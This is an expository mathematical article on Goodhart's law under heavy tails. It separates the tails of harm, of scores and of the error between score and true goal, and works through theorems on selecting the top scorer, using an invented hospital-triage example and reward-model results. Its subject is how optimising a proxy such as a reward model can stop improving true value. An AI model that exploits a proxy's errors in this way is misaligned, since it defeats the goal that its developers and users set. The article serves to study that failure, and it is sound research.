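# Heavy Tails in Harm, in Scores and in the Error Between Score and Goal

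## What a heavy tail is, and three things that can have one

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people start optimising for it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". People now apply the law wherever someone optimises a stand-in for what they want. Exam results and citation counts are old examples of such stand-ins. A newer one is the reward model, a model that imitates human ratings and that developers often use to train other AI models.

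How much goes wrong depends partly on extreme cases, so much of the mathematical work on the law is about heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. People use "heavy-tailed" to make three different claims. Some mean that harms are heavy-tailed, with most accidents small and a few enormous. Others mean that measured scores are heavy-tailed, or that the gap between the score and the real goal is. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

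### Light and heavy tails

The right tail of a random quantity Y is the probability P(Y > x) that Y exceeds a high level x. This probability always shrinks towards zero as x grows, but it shrinks faster for some distributions than for others. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, a 2022 textbook by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, classifies tails by comparing them with the exponential distribution. Y is heavy-tailed if, for every positive rate μ, the ratio of P(Y > x) to e^(−μx) reaches arbitrarily large values as x increases. Y is light-tailed if the ratio stays bounded for at least one positive μ, however small.

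| Distribution | P(Y > x) shrinks roughly like | P(Y > 10) | P(Y > 100) | Average overshoot, given Y > x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | e^(−x²/2) | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ | shrinks to 0 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | e^(−x) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | always 1 |
| Lognormal (its logarithm is the normal above) | e^(−(ln x)²/2) | 0.011 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | grows, about x / ln x |
| Pareto (minimum 1, exponent 2) | x⁻² | 0.010 | 10⁻⁴ | grows, equal to x |

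The normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while the lognormal and Pareto have heavy ones. The two heavy tails are almost indistinguishable at x = 10 but differ by a factor of about fifty by x = 100, which illustrates how hard it is to identify a tail from a modest sample.

The last column is perhaps the most useful for intuition. *Subexponential Distributions*, Goldie and Klüppelberg's survey of the mathematics, calls it the mean-excess function. Once an exponential quantity has passed x, how much further it is likely to go doesn't depend on x. With the Pareto distribution in the table, losses above 1 million average 2 million, and losses above 10 million average 20 million.

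The Pareto distribution is the standard example of a power law, where P(Y > x) ≈ x^(−a) for large x. The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite when a ≤ 2, and the mean is also infinite when a ≤ 1. Some papers instead give the exponent of the density, which falls as x^(−(a+1)). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives density exponents, so its β = 3.5 is a = 2.5 here.

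One of the main theorems on selection requires a property slightly stronger than a heavy tail. A distribution is subexponential if, for two independent draws Y₁ and Y₂, the ratio of P(Y₁ + Y₂ > x) to P(Y₁ > x) tends to 2 as x grows. Goldie and Klüppelberg's survey includes a proof that this is equivalent to saying that when the sum is very large, it is almost always because one of the draws is very large. Two draws from the Pareto distribution in the table can add up to more than 100 if one of them exceeds 100 or if both exceed 50. The chance that one exceeds 100 is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, while the chance that both exceed 50 is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, over a thousand times smaller. For two standard normals adding up to more than 10, by contrast, two values above 5 are about five billion times as likely as one value above 10.

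The lognormal and the Pareto are both subexponential, as are practically all the heavy-tailed distributions that people use. (A warning for readers of machine-learning theory: there the same word often means a tail at least as light as an exponential, which is close to the opposite.)

"Heavy-tailed" is also used loosely, and Nair and colleagues remark that five people from different communities would probably define it in five ways. Some people reserve the term for distributions with infinite variance, which excludes the lognormal because all its moments are finite. A quantity with a largest possible value cannot have a heavy tail. This matters for AI because a language model with a limited context window has finitely many inputs, so its reward has a maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) therefore calls a distribution effectively heavy-tailed when its values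 become large enough and a heavy-tailed model fits it well over its range.

### One hospital, three distributions

Suppose that a hospital wants a new triage rule for its emergency department, a fixed procedure that decides which patient a doctor sees first. A vendor's program has generated 10,000 candidate rules. Trying them all on real patients is out of the question, so the hospital runs each one in a simulator of the department and adopts the rule with the highest score. (The hospital and its numbers are invented.)

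The score U is the number of life-years per 1,000 patients that the simulator predicts a rule will gain over the present rule. The true value V is the number the rule would gain with real patients, on average over the long run, after subtracting the harm it does. The error is X = U − V, which is positive when the simulator overestimates the rule's value. Suppose rule 4211 has a score of 12 and a true value of 7, an error of +5, while rule 87 has a score of 9 and a true value of 11, an error of −2. The hospital prefers rule 4211 because of its higher score, and so gains 4 fewer life-years per 1,000 patients than it would with rule 87.

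Harm, L, is the size of one loss when something goes wrong, counted as a positive number. A patient with a sprained ankle who waits too long loses almost nothing. A missed case of sepsis in a small child may lead to the loss of 70 life-years, and a software fault that reverses the queue for a whole night may lead to the loss of several hundred.

Writing U = V + X assumes very little, since X is defined as the difference between U and V. U and V must share a scale, though. If the simulator's scores were twice the true figure plus noise, X would contain a copy of V, and one would want to halve the scores first. The main assumptions are claims about X, and the strongest is that X is independent of V.

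There are three distributions to keep apart. For each one, it helps to say what a single draw is and which tail matters, because most of the confusion in this area comes from leaving those two things out.

The first thing that can have a heavy tail is the severity of adverse events. The hospital has fixed one rule, and each draw is one event under that rule. The right tail of L matters here because it contains the enormous losses. Harm counts against value, so the same events sit in the *left* tail of any chart of gains, and two people can easily misunderstand each other about which tail they mean. However skewed the severities are, they contribute only a single number to V, the rule's true value. That number is how often events happen times their mean size (provided that the mean is finite).

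The distribution of scores is over candidate rules. Each draw is one rule, and there are 10,000 rules no matter how many patients the hospital treats. Only the right tail matters, because the hospital chooses from the highest-scoring rules.

Simulator error also varies across candidate rules, but it can't be calculated from the simulator's output without knowing V. The right tail is again the one to worry about, because the hospital will not choose a rule with an error of −50. It may miss a good rule that way, but it does not adopt a bad one. Thomas and Kwa (2023) note in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the forum post that grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, that the effect they study depends only on how the right tail of X compares with the right tail of V across the same candidates.

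A quick way to tell which distribution someone means is to ask what would change it. If a second vendor contributes 5,000 reckless rules, the spreads of scores and errors change, but the severity of events under rule 87 does not. If a new motorway brings in mass casualties, severity under rule 87 can change at once. The scores stay the same until someone updates the simulator, so the change in severity shows up in the errors.

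The first half of that test also shows that a claim about the tail of a score or an error means little without knowing where the candidates come from. The distribution of candidates before any selection is usually called the base distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang include one explicitly in their model and allow it to be elaborate, for example the distribution of neural networks after 100,000 training steps. Thomas and Kwa left theirs implicit, and a reviewer of the post complained that its meaning "is not discussed".

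I think the complaint has some force, because the choice can change what one sees.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the rewards that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gives to text written by a chat model and to strings of random tokens. The rewards for the chat model's text looked roughly normally distributed. The plots for the random strings were ambiguous, with an outlier that a heavy tail could explain.

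Even careful papers switch between the three distributions. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove results about the tail of the error, but in their closing remarks they write that the tail of the *proxy metric* seems to decide whether Goodhart's law applies. In the next sentence they call for a catalogue of tasks subject to "heavy tail losses", where "loss" may mean a training loss rather than damage. The paper also defines the error once as goal minus metric and elsewhere as metric minus goal. Candidates whose metric exceeds their goal value fall in the left tail under the first definition and in the right tail under the second.

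### The place of the example in Goodhart's law

Scott Garrabrant distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes them in more detail. The hospital's basic problem is the regressional one, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error. In the extremal case, selection reaches candidates so unusual that the old relation between score and goal no longer holds, as when the top rule sends nearly everyone home and the simulator doesn't model what happens to them there. In the causal case, an intervention breaks the link between score and goal, as when staff record shorter waits without shortening them. In the adversarial case, somebody else exploits the measure. For example, a vendor who knows the simulator might tune rules to its blind spots.

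In the regressional case, Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus normally distributed noise, and they regard the resulting effect as the only one that no measure can avoid unless it is exact. Thomas and Kwa also place their work in this case, but they allow the noise to have any tail.

### "Catastrophic", "strong" and "weak"

Catastrophic Goodhart, as Kwa and colleagues define it, means that expected true value falls back to where it started as the score is optimised ever harder. The average of V among candidates with U ≥ t approaches the average of V among all candidates as t grows. The hospital would have run 10,000 simulations and ended up, on average, with a rule no better than one picked at random.

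The name is easy to misread, as a reader of the original post pointed out, because returning to the starting level is not very bad. The authors replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network that entirely loses its skill at one task when someone trains it on another. Such a network does about as badly as chance, not much worse, and they did not have a global catastrophe in mind. They added that the starting level may be bad enough. If alignment training leaves a model no better aligned than before, the developer has failed, and a very capable system acting at random might do terrible things. The hospital has a small version of this problem because its starting level is the average of the 10,000 candidates, which need not match the rule now in use. If that average is −3, patients lose 3 life-years per thousand when the hospital falls back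 to it.

A worse outcome is for true value to fall below the starting level, so that the hospital would have done better to pick a rule at random. Selecting on the score can cause this on average only if error and value are dependent, a fact Thomas and Kwa leave to readers as an exercise.

"Catastrophe" also has an everyday sense, a single event that does enormous damage. Insurers use the word this way when they group fire, windstorm and flood cover as catastrophe insurance, which Goldie and Klüppelberg give as an example of where subexponential distributions arise. This kind of catastrophe doesn't require selection. The hospital could have picked the best of all 10,000 rules, with a true value well above zero, and still lose 900 life-years in one night.

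"Strong" and "weak" Goodhart are no safer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation between goal and measure among the top scorers only. They speak of a weak Goodhart's law when that correlation is near zero and a strong one when it is negative, and they add an infinite version in which the expected goal falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi define the terms mostly by where the goal ends up. In their table, "strong" means that optimisation drives the expected goal to its minimum, and "weak" that the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum. "Benign" covers the case where the correlation vanishes but the goal reaches its maximum anyway. Applying both sets of definitions to the cases in the 2024 paper gives this:

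| Goal and error | What happens to the expected goal | 2024 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | rises without limit | weak | benign |
| Uniform goal, exponential error, independent | rises, then stays level | weak | weak |
| Uniform goal, power-law error, independent | rises, then falls back to its starting level | strong | weak |
| Error tail heaviest for the worst candidates | falls without limit | infinite | strong |

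The third row is the most confusing. It is catastrophic Goodhart under another name, and "strong" wrongly suggests that optimisation left things worse than before. The hospital ends below its peak, so it would have done better to stop selecting earlier, but it ends no lower than it began. Thomas and Kwa use "weak Goodhart" for a milder case with no fall, in which the candidates with the most extreme scores are good but not the very best.

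## How choosing the highest score divides it between value and error

A candidate can score highly because it is good, because the score flatters it, or both. The tails of the value V and the error X determine which explanation is most common. In what follows, V and X are independent, and optimising means keeping only the candidates whose score U = V + X reaches some threshold t. Both are strong assumptions, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges. Real training does more than discard low scorers, and errors often depend on what one is measuring, but the simple model gives exact answers.

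### A candidate that scores 20

Suppose true value and error both average 0 across all candidates, and one candidate scores 20. How much of the 20 should we expect to be value?

The table gives the answer for two shapes of distribution, the standard normal and Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (t₃). The t₃ distribution is a bell-shaped curve that is a little wider than the normal and has a power-law tail with exponent a = 3.

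| Distribution of V | Distribution of X | Expected V at a score of 20 | Where V lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 10 | 95% of the time between 8.6 and 11.4 |
| Normal | t₃ | 0.2 | 95% of the time between −1.8 and 2.2 |
| t₃ | Normal | 19.8 | 95% of the time between 17.8 and 21.8 |
| t₃ | t₃ | 10 | 97% of the time below 5 or above 15 |

These figures come from considering every way of splitting 20 into a value v and an error 20 − v. The likelihood of each split is the density of V at v times the density of X at 20 − v.

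With two normals, that product is e^(−v²/2) × e^(−(20−v)²/2). An even split gives e^(−100), while a value of 0 with an error of 20 gives e^(−200), so the even split is e^100 times as likely. The probability of extreme values falls very quickly under a normal distribution. Among draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach 5. A total of 20 is therefore far more likely to come from two moderately large numbers than from one very large number.

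If value and error both have t₃ distributions, uneven splits of the score become more likely than even ones. The density of t₃ is proportional to (1 + x²/3)^(−2), so a split of 0 and 20 is 77 times as likely as a split of 10 and 10. The expected value is still 10, by symmetry, but almost no candidate with this score has a value near 10. The score is equally likely to be nearly all value or nearly all error. The exponential distribution is the boundary between favoring even splits and favoring uneven ones. If both densities shrink like e^(−x), every split of the 20 into two positive parts is equally likely.

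The 0.2 in the second row comes from the slope of the error's log density. For t₃, the logarithm of the density is −2 ln(1 + x²/3) plus a constant, and its slope is −4x/(3 + x²), which is close to −4/x when x is large. At x = 20 the slope is about −0.2. If V is larger by 1, the error need only be 19 instead of 20, and an error of 19 is about e^0.2 times as likely. Learning that the score is 20 therefore multiplies the normal density of V by e^(0.2v):

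e^(−v²/2) × e^(0.2v) ∝ e^(−(v − 0.2)²/2)

This is the same bell curve as before, shifted right by 0.2. At a high score u, the shift is about 4/u, where 4 is a + 1, the exponent of the error's density. The shift shrinks as u grows, so a higher score is weaker evidence of value. If V and X swap distributions, the expected error is 0.2 and the expected value is the remaining 19.8.

The slope of the error's log density gives a quick answer for other errors too. An exponential error with rate λ has a log density that falls with constant slope λ, so a standard normal V shifts up by λ at high scores and rises no further. A normal error's log density gets steeper further out, so expected V grows without limit. With a heavy-tailed error, the slope flattens towards zero and the gain in V disappears.

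If V and X are both standard normal, only about one candidate in 10⁴⁵ scores 20 or higher. If X is t₃ instead, about one in 7,000 does, so the winner among the hospital's 10,000 triage rules might well score that high. The hospital would then adopt a rule worth 0.2 life-years per 1,000 patients on average. A rule scoring about 3.4 would be better on average, because expected V peaks there at 1.0 and falls to 0.4 by a score of 10.

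### The same problem in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians know this calculation as a conflict between a prior and an observation. The distribution of V is the prior, the score is the observation and X is the measurement error. *Bayesian surprise* (2017), a blog post, uses normal and Cauchy distributions to work through cases where the observation is far from what one expected. The Cauchy distribution is Student's t with 1 degree of freedom, and its tail is even heavier than that of t₃. If the prior is normal and the measurement error is Cauchy, one should keep roughly the same belief as before. If the prior is Cauchy and the error is normal, one should believe the observation. If both are Cauchy, the posterior distribution has two peaks, one near the center of the prior and one near the observation.

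In *Bayesian Robustness Modeling* (2006), Andrade and O'Hagan credit Bruno de Finetti with first observing this result in 1961, and Dennis Lindley with suggesting in 1968 that heavy-tailed distributions would make inferences more robust to outliers. In 1973, Philip Dawid established conditions under which a sufficiently extreme observation loses all its influence. Anthony O'Hagan extended the analysis to samples of several observations in 1979.

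*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of this work. When two sources of information conflict, normal models usually produce a compromise, which may be a value that neither source supports. Heavy-tailed models usually favour one source and, as the conflict becomes more extreme, reject the other wholly or partly. In the simple cases above, they reject the source with the heavier tail, because a large deviation in that source is more plausible.

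For a statistician, this is a reason to choose a heavy-tailed error model, since such a model keeps one extreme reading from ruining an estimate. The same arithmetic applies to the hospital, but its position is worse because it has searched 10,000 readings for the most extreme one, which a careful statistician would be most ready to discard. Knowing the tail of the error would help the hospital only if it were willing to pass over its top scorer.

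O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the proofs of the Bayesian results deal with models much simpler than those in routine use. The same limitation applies to U = V + X.

### When harder selection ends up achieving nothing

The score-of-20 example fixed the score and asked about V. For selection, one wants the average of V over all candidates with U ≥ t, written E[V | U ≥ t], and what happens to it as t rises. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues gives conditions for catastrophic Goodhart, in which this average returns to E[V]:

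- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- For some power p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

The last condition requires the tail of V to be lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. (The proof also assumes that V has a density, which its authors suspect is unnecessary.)

The theorem rests on the principle of one big jump, which is that when a sum of subexponential draws is very large, one draw usually accounts for most of it. Here the error is much more likely than the value to be very large, so nearly every candidate above a very high threshold is there because of its error. When the error alone exceeds the threshold, the candidate qualifies whatever its value V, so V keeps its original distribution and average among these candidates.

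Turning this into a proof takes some bookkeeping. A candidate with true value v passes if its error exceeds t − v. Compared with a candidate of value 0, its chance of passing is

Q(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t)

The average value of the candidates that pass is E[V Q(V)] / E[Q(V)], which is the original average with each v weighted by Q(v). If Q were 1 everywhere, this would equal E[V]. The proof shows that the values of v where Q(v) differs from 1 have an effect on this average that goes to zero as t grows.

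Kwa and colleagues cut the range of V into four regions at −h, h and t − h. The number h grows with t, but so slowly that P(X > t − h) and P(X > t) become practically equal. For example, V and X could have right tails P(V > x) ≈ x^(−5) and P(X > x) ≈ x^(−3) for large x, with a threshold of t = 1,000, h = 10, and a left tail of V no heavier than its right one.

Nearly all candidates have V between −10 and 10. Q runs only from 0.97 to 1.03 across this range, because with an error tail this flat, an error of at least 990 is only slightly more likely than one of at least 1,010. The candidates in this range that pass therefore have almost the same distribution of V as all the candidates in it.

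Very few candidates had **V below −10** before selection, and selection makes them rarer still because Q is below 1 in this region. Since V has a finite mean, the region's contribution to the average shrinks to zero as h grows.

**V between 10 and 990.** These candidates need an error of more than 10, so both V and X have to be fairly large. By the one-big-jump principle, that is an unusual way to reach 1,000. In the example, they make up about one in 100,000 of the candidates that pass. Even if they all had a value of 1,000, they would add only 0.01 to the average.

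When V is above 990, the value makes up nearly all of the score. A value this large is about a million times rarer than an error of the same size (1,000^(−5) against 1,000^(−3)), but each such candidate is worth around 1,000, so together they add about 0.001.

The calculation for V above 990 shows why the factor of t^p is needed. Each extremely good candidate adds roughly t to the total, so such candidates must be rarer than extremely large positive errors by more than a factor of t. Otherwise they would keep the average up on their own. A similar division of the range shows that the denominator E[Q(V)] tends to 1, which completes the proof.

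For power laws, the condition means that the tail exponent of V must exceed that of X by more than 1. If X has exponent 3 and V has exponent 3.5, the condition fails. The error still has the heavier tail, and the proportion of excellent candidates among the top scorers still shrinks, roughly as t^(−0.5). But each excellent candidate is worth about t, so the average value rises like t^0.5. A hospital choosing this way would almost always pick a candidate that scored high only because of error, yet its expected gain would grow without limit. The common summary that a heavier-tailed error makes optimisation useless leaves out this case. Whether the result is good for the hospital depends on how many times it gets to choose.

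When the exponents are equal, the relative scale of V and X determines how often a high score comes from value rather than error. If both have exponent 3 but V is on half the scale, a very large error is 2³ = 8 times as common as an equally large value. About one in nine top scorers then has a very large value, no matter how high the threshold. For heavy tails that are lighter than any power law, such as e^(−√x), a difference in scale matters much more. Halving the scale of V is then enough to satisfy the conditions of the theorem, and Thomas and Kwa include an example of this kind in their post. They also note that V and X can be swapped in the theorem. If V has the much heavier tail, the expected *error* returns to its starting level, and nearly all of a high score is value.

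### When harder selection keeps paying

Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues covers the favourable case. V and X are again independent, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and the tail of the error satisfies

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit as t increases, whatever the tail of V looks like. For a standard normal error, the ratio is just under 1% at t = 4 and about 0.02% at t = 8, so a normal error meets the conditions. For an exponential error, the ratio is the same at every t, so the theorem doesn't apply.

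This proof is much shorter than the other one. Suppose the target is an average V of 50, and compare the candidates with V below 50 to those with V above 51. The better group may be very rare, but because V has no upper bound, it makes up a fixed share of all candidates that is greater than zero. A candidate in the worse group needs an error of more than t − 50 to pass the threshold t, while an error of t − 51 is enough for a candidate in the better group. By the condition on the tail, the ratio of the first probability to the second tends to 0 as t rises, so with a high enough threshold, the better group outnumbers the worse one by any chosen factor among the candidates that pass. The few from the worse group can't lower the average much, because selection within that group also favours higher values of V. The average therefore exceeds 50 once t is high enough, and the same argument works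 for any other target.

The condition is a little stronger than having a tail lighter than every exponential, because it also rules out tails that fall in large steps. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical sequel to Thomas and Kwa's post, contains earlier versions of both proofs and notes that the average may not converge if the error's tail falls in very large steps. It adds that the step of 1 in the condition could be any fixed number.

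### How selective one can be before it matters

Both theorems describe the limit of infinitely strong selection, which nobody reaches in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study what happens for particular distributions as selection approaches that limit. They again use the correlation between V and U among top scorers, here the top share α. (Their symbols are G for the goal and M for the measure.) In what follows, ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of V.

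Their Theorem 1 takes V to be uniform between 0 and 1, with an exponential error. If the error averages 0.1 and the threshold t is above 1, every candidate needs a positive error to pass, and a candidate of value v passes with probability e^(−10(t − v)) = e^(−10t) × e^(10v). Raising t shrinks the factor e^(−10t), which is the same for every candidate, so fewer pass but the distribution of values among them stays the same. Their expected V stays at about 0.9, or one minus the average error. This plateau starts when 10% of candidates are left, and from then on the correlation between score and value among the candidates left is exactly zero.

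With a normal V and a normal error (Theorem 2), the correlation among top scorers also tends to zero, but only about as fast as 1/√ln(1/α). As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard selection as safe while α is larger than e^(−1/(2ε²)). If ε is 0.1, that threshold is one candidate in 5 × 10²¹, where the correlation is still about 0.7. The correlation falls because the top scorers all have nearly the same score, which leaves little variation for V to correlate with. Expected V keeps rising as α shrinks, so a vanishing correlation is not by itself a sign that selection has stopped working.

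When V is uniform and the error follows a power law, expected V rises at first, then drops steeply and returns to its starting level of one half, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plots show for a tail exponent of 2.5. During the drop, the correlation among top scorers is negative. Their Theorem 3 shows that this correlation approaches zero from below as α shrinks. Theorem 4 gives its value when errors are tiny and the threshold is just above the range of V. In that setting, the correlation is most negative, at about −1/2, when the tail exponent is around 3.

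The negative correlation follows from the way power laws overshoot. Among the candidates of value v that pass the threshold, the average score is

t + (t − v) / (a − 1)

With a = 3 and a threshold of 3, passing candidates of value 0 have an average score of 4.5, while those of value 1 average only 4. The candidates of value 0 need larger errors to pass, so they exceed the threshold by more on average and end up at the top of the list.

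El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping a smaller share of candidates than about ε can be counterproductive. If score and value have a correlation of 0.99 across all candidates, ε is 0.14, so they would advise against keeping fewer than the top 14%. This seems too strict even for their own example. Parts of their calculation treat V as having a variance of 1, but a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. After correcting for that, expected V peaks when one keeps about the top 4%. Even with such a high correlation, keeping a smaller share than that lowers expected V.

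The limit is so low because V cannot exceed 1. Once a candidate's V is close to 1, further selection can only find error. If V also has a power-law tail, selection can fail much later. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the tail exponent is 6 for V and 2.5 for the error, and the correlation turns clearly negative only when selection keeps about one candidate in 2²², or roughly 4 million. A developer who tested the score on a million candidates would have seen selection work well at every level tested.

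That figure also needs correcting. The paper gives the error's standard deviation as 1/256 of V's, but its formula for the error's scale appears to be inverted. The formula as printed, which produces the turn near 2²², makes the error's standard deviation about 14% of V's. With a true ratio of 1/256, a rough calculation puts the turn beyond one in 2⁴⁰.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 5 gives the general result for two power laws. If V has the heavier tail, the correlation among top scorers tends to 1, so the score tracks V almost perfectly. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation tends to 0, and the paper presents it as negative as it approaches 0. The sign depends on a constant that the paper describes as positive, but a line of algebra shows that the constant is positive only when the two exponents differ by more than 1. For a smaller difference, the correlation approaches 0 from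 above. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues has the same boundary, which determines whether the rare excellent candidates can keep the average high.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis did not settle one case. For a uniform V and a lognormal error with a standard deviation of 0.25, their numerical results show expected V rising, falling, and then rising again to a higher level than before. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if it is right, expected V must eventually return to one half, because the lognormal is subexponential and a bounded V meets the other conditions for catastrophic Goodhart. But at a threshold of 100, which fewer than one candidate in 10⁸⁰ would pass, expected V would still be about 0.57. The limit therefore doesn't matter in practice for this error, and knowing that an error is heavy-tailed isn't enough to judge whether it is a reason for concern.

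### Why selection never does worse than chance

If value and error are independent, selecting for a high score can't lower expected value below where it started, even when the two are negatively correlated among top scorers. E[V | U ≥ t] is at least E[V] for every threshold t.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof. Among candidates with the same error, say 5, a score of at least t means a true value V of at least t − 5. Removing the candidates below some value can't lower the average, so those that pass have an average V at least as high as that of the whole group with error 5. Because value and error are independent, the whole group's average V is E[V]. The same holds for every other error, and the candidates above the threshold are a mixture of these groups, so their average V is also at least E[V].

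The argument extends to any procedure that gives higher-scoring candidates a better chance of being chosen, such as drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score, because one can build such a procedure out of thresholds. It does not extend to candidates with one exact score. Suppose that the true value V is standard normal and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. A candidate that scores exactly 9 almost certainly has a true value of −1, which is below average, but candidates that score 9 *or more* have an average true value of about +0.29.

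The lower bound is consistent with the negative correlation because the bound compares top scorers with the whole population, while the correlation compares them with one another. In the example with a normal V and a t₃ error, expected V is 1.0 at a score of 3.4, 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.2 at a score of 20. Among candidates scoring above 4, higher scores go with lower values, so the hospital should have stopped earlier. But all of those averages are still above 0, the average for a rule picked at random. The proof relies on independence when it equates the average V of the group with error 5 to E[V]. If large errors occur mainly among bad candidates, that equality fails and selection can reduce expected value below the population average.

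## Why a heavy-tailed score is not evidence of heavy-tailed error

Suppose that the hospital plots its 10,000 scores and finds a power-law tail. The tail alone is no reason to blame the simulator and distrust the top of the list, because it could come from value instead of error. For example, V could be standard normal with an independent t₃ error, or V could be t₃ with an independent standard normal error. The score U has the same distribution in both cases, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. But selection has opposite effects in the two cases. As shown earlier, the expected value at a score of 20 is 0.2 in the first case and 19.8 in the second.

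Collecting more scores doesn't help distinguish the two cases. Another ten million simulator runs would give a more precise estimate of the distribution of U, but that distribution is the same in both cases, so any set of scores is equally likely under either. The hospital's odds on the first case against the second should therefore be the same after seeing the scores as before. The swap works for every pair of independent distributions.

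The hospital can draw one conclusion. If V + X exceeds x, then at least one of the two exceeds x/2, so

P(U > x) ≤ P(V > x/2) + P(X > x/2)

If the value V and the error X both had light tails, the score U would too. A heavy-tailed score therefore means that at least one of them is heavy-tailed. Someone who had expected both to be light now has more reason to worry that the error is heavy-tailed, but also more reason to hope that the value is, because both probabilities rise by the same factor.

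To separate the two cases, the hospital needs information from outside the scores. It could try a top-scoring rule on real patients, or score the same rules again with independent errors. A rule that scored 20 would then score close to 0 in the first case and close to 20 in the second. Rerunning the same simulator with new random numbers is a poor substitute, because any mistake built into the simulator recurs and looks like value. The remaining option is to know the distribution of the error in advance, which is sometimes possible when the error comes from random sampling.

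### From a light-tailed score to a light-tailed error

The reverse inference is better founded. Kwa and colleagues took the mostly light-tailed scores of the reward models they tested as a strong indication that the errors have light tails too. (It is easy to get the finding backwards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, cite the paper as showing heavy-tailed behaviour in reward-model scores. Heavy tails are the subject of its theorems, not what its authors found in most of their samples.)

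If value and error are independent, a light right tail in U does imply a light right tail in X. For any μ > 0, independence gives

E[e^(μU)] = E[e^(μV)] × E[e^(μX)]

When U is light-tailed, the left side is finite for some small enough μ. Both factors on the right are positive, so both must also be finite. Since P(X > x) ≤ e^(−μx) × E[e^(μX)], and E[e^(μX)] is finite, the error's tail has an exponential bound.

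A cruder argument gives a numerical bound. Suppose that half of the hospital's candidate rules have a true value of at least −3. Any of these with an error above 23 must score above 20. Because error is independent of true value, these rules make up half of all rules with errors above 23. So if only one rule in a million scores above 20, at most two in a million can have errors above 23.

The inference fails without independence between X and V. Let X = −V + W, where W is light-tailed and independent of V. Then U = V + X = W, which is light-tailed however heavy-tailed V is. The score contains no information about V, so selecting on it leaves the expected value of V unchanged at every threshold. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that U can be light-tailed while X and V are both heavy-tailed, but they call this unusual and don't expect it in practice.

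X is by definition U − V, so any part of the true value that the score omits appears in the error with its sign reversed. That omission is enough to make value and error cancel, although cancellation would certainly be unusual if the two had separate causes. Since Kwa and colleagues themselves think that independence is violated in practice, their inference rests on a judgement about how reward models go wrong, which the theorem can't settle.

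One can at least say what the bad case requires. A large positive error needs either a high score or a very low true value:

P(X > x) ≤ P(U > x/2) + P(V < −x/2)

If U has a light right tail, the error can have a heavy right tail only if V has a heavy *left* tail. Some candidates must be far worse than a light tail would allow, and the score must leave out much of how bad they are. If the worst thing a chatbot's answer can do is waste somebody's time, the footnote is probably right. The footnote is less safe to rely on for triage rules. A rule that would lose 500 life-years per 1,000 patients, but scores 3 because the simulator doesn't model the failure, has an error of +503, and a histogram of scores would not look unusual.

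Even then, a heavy-tailed error isn't always dangerous. If the simulator registers half of all damage, a rule with a true value of −400 scores about −200. Its error is +200, but no one would adopt a rule with such a low score.

### Changing the scale of the score

Rescaling a score can change its tail without changing which rules are selected. Suppose all the hospital's scores are positive and the vendor's software starts reporting their natural logarithms. Rule 4211 now scores 2.48 instead of 12, and rule 87 scores 2.20 instead of 9. The ranking is unchanged, so the best of any n candidates is still the best, and the rules that passed a threshold of t now pass a threshold of ln t. But a Pareto tail x^(−a) becomes an exponential tail e^(−ax), so the score goes from heavy-tailed to light-tailed. Subtracting the true values of 7 and 11 from the new scores gives "errors" of −4.5 and −8.8 instead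 of +5 and −2.

Raising a light-tailed score to a power can make it heavy-tailed. Zhang and colleagues study sub-Weibull distributions, whose tails lie below 2e^(−(x/K)^θ) for some constant K. A normal distribution has θ = 2, an exponential has θ = 1, and any θ below 1 allows heavy tails. As a rule of thumb, they treat sub-Weibull variables as powers of variables with normal-like tails. Raising a variable to the power k divides θ by k, so the square of a normal variable is on the boundary and its cube, with θ = 2/3, is heavy-tailed. Cubing keeps all scores in the same order, including negative ones. If value and error are both normal, selecting on U³ therefore works exactly as well as selecting on U, even though U³ and its error, U³ − V, are both heavy-tailed.

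This matters when someone makes a reward heavy-tailed to study the effect. The appendices to Zhang and colleagues' paper cover a power transformation and the addition of Weibull noise. With best-of-n, only the noise can change which candidate wins, because the power transformation preserves the candidates' order.

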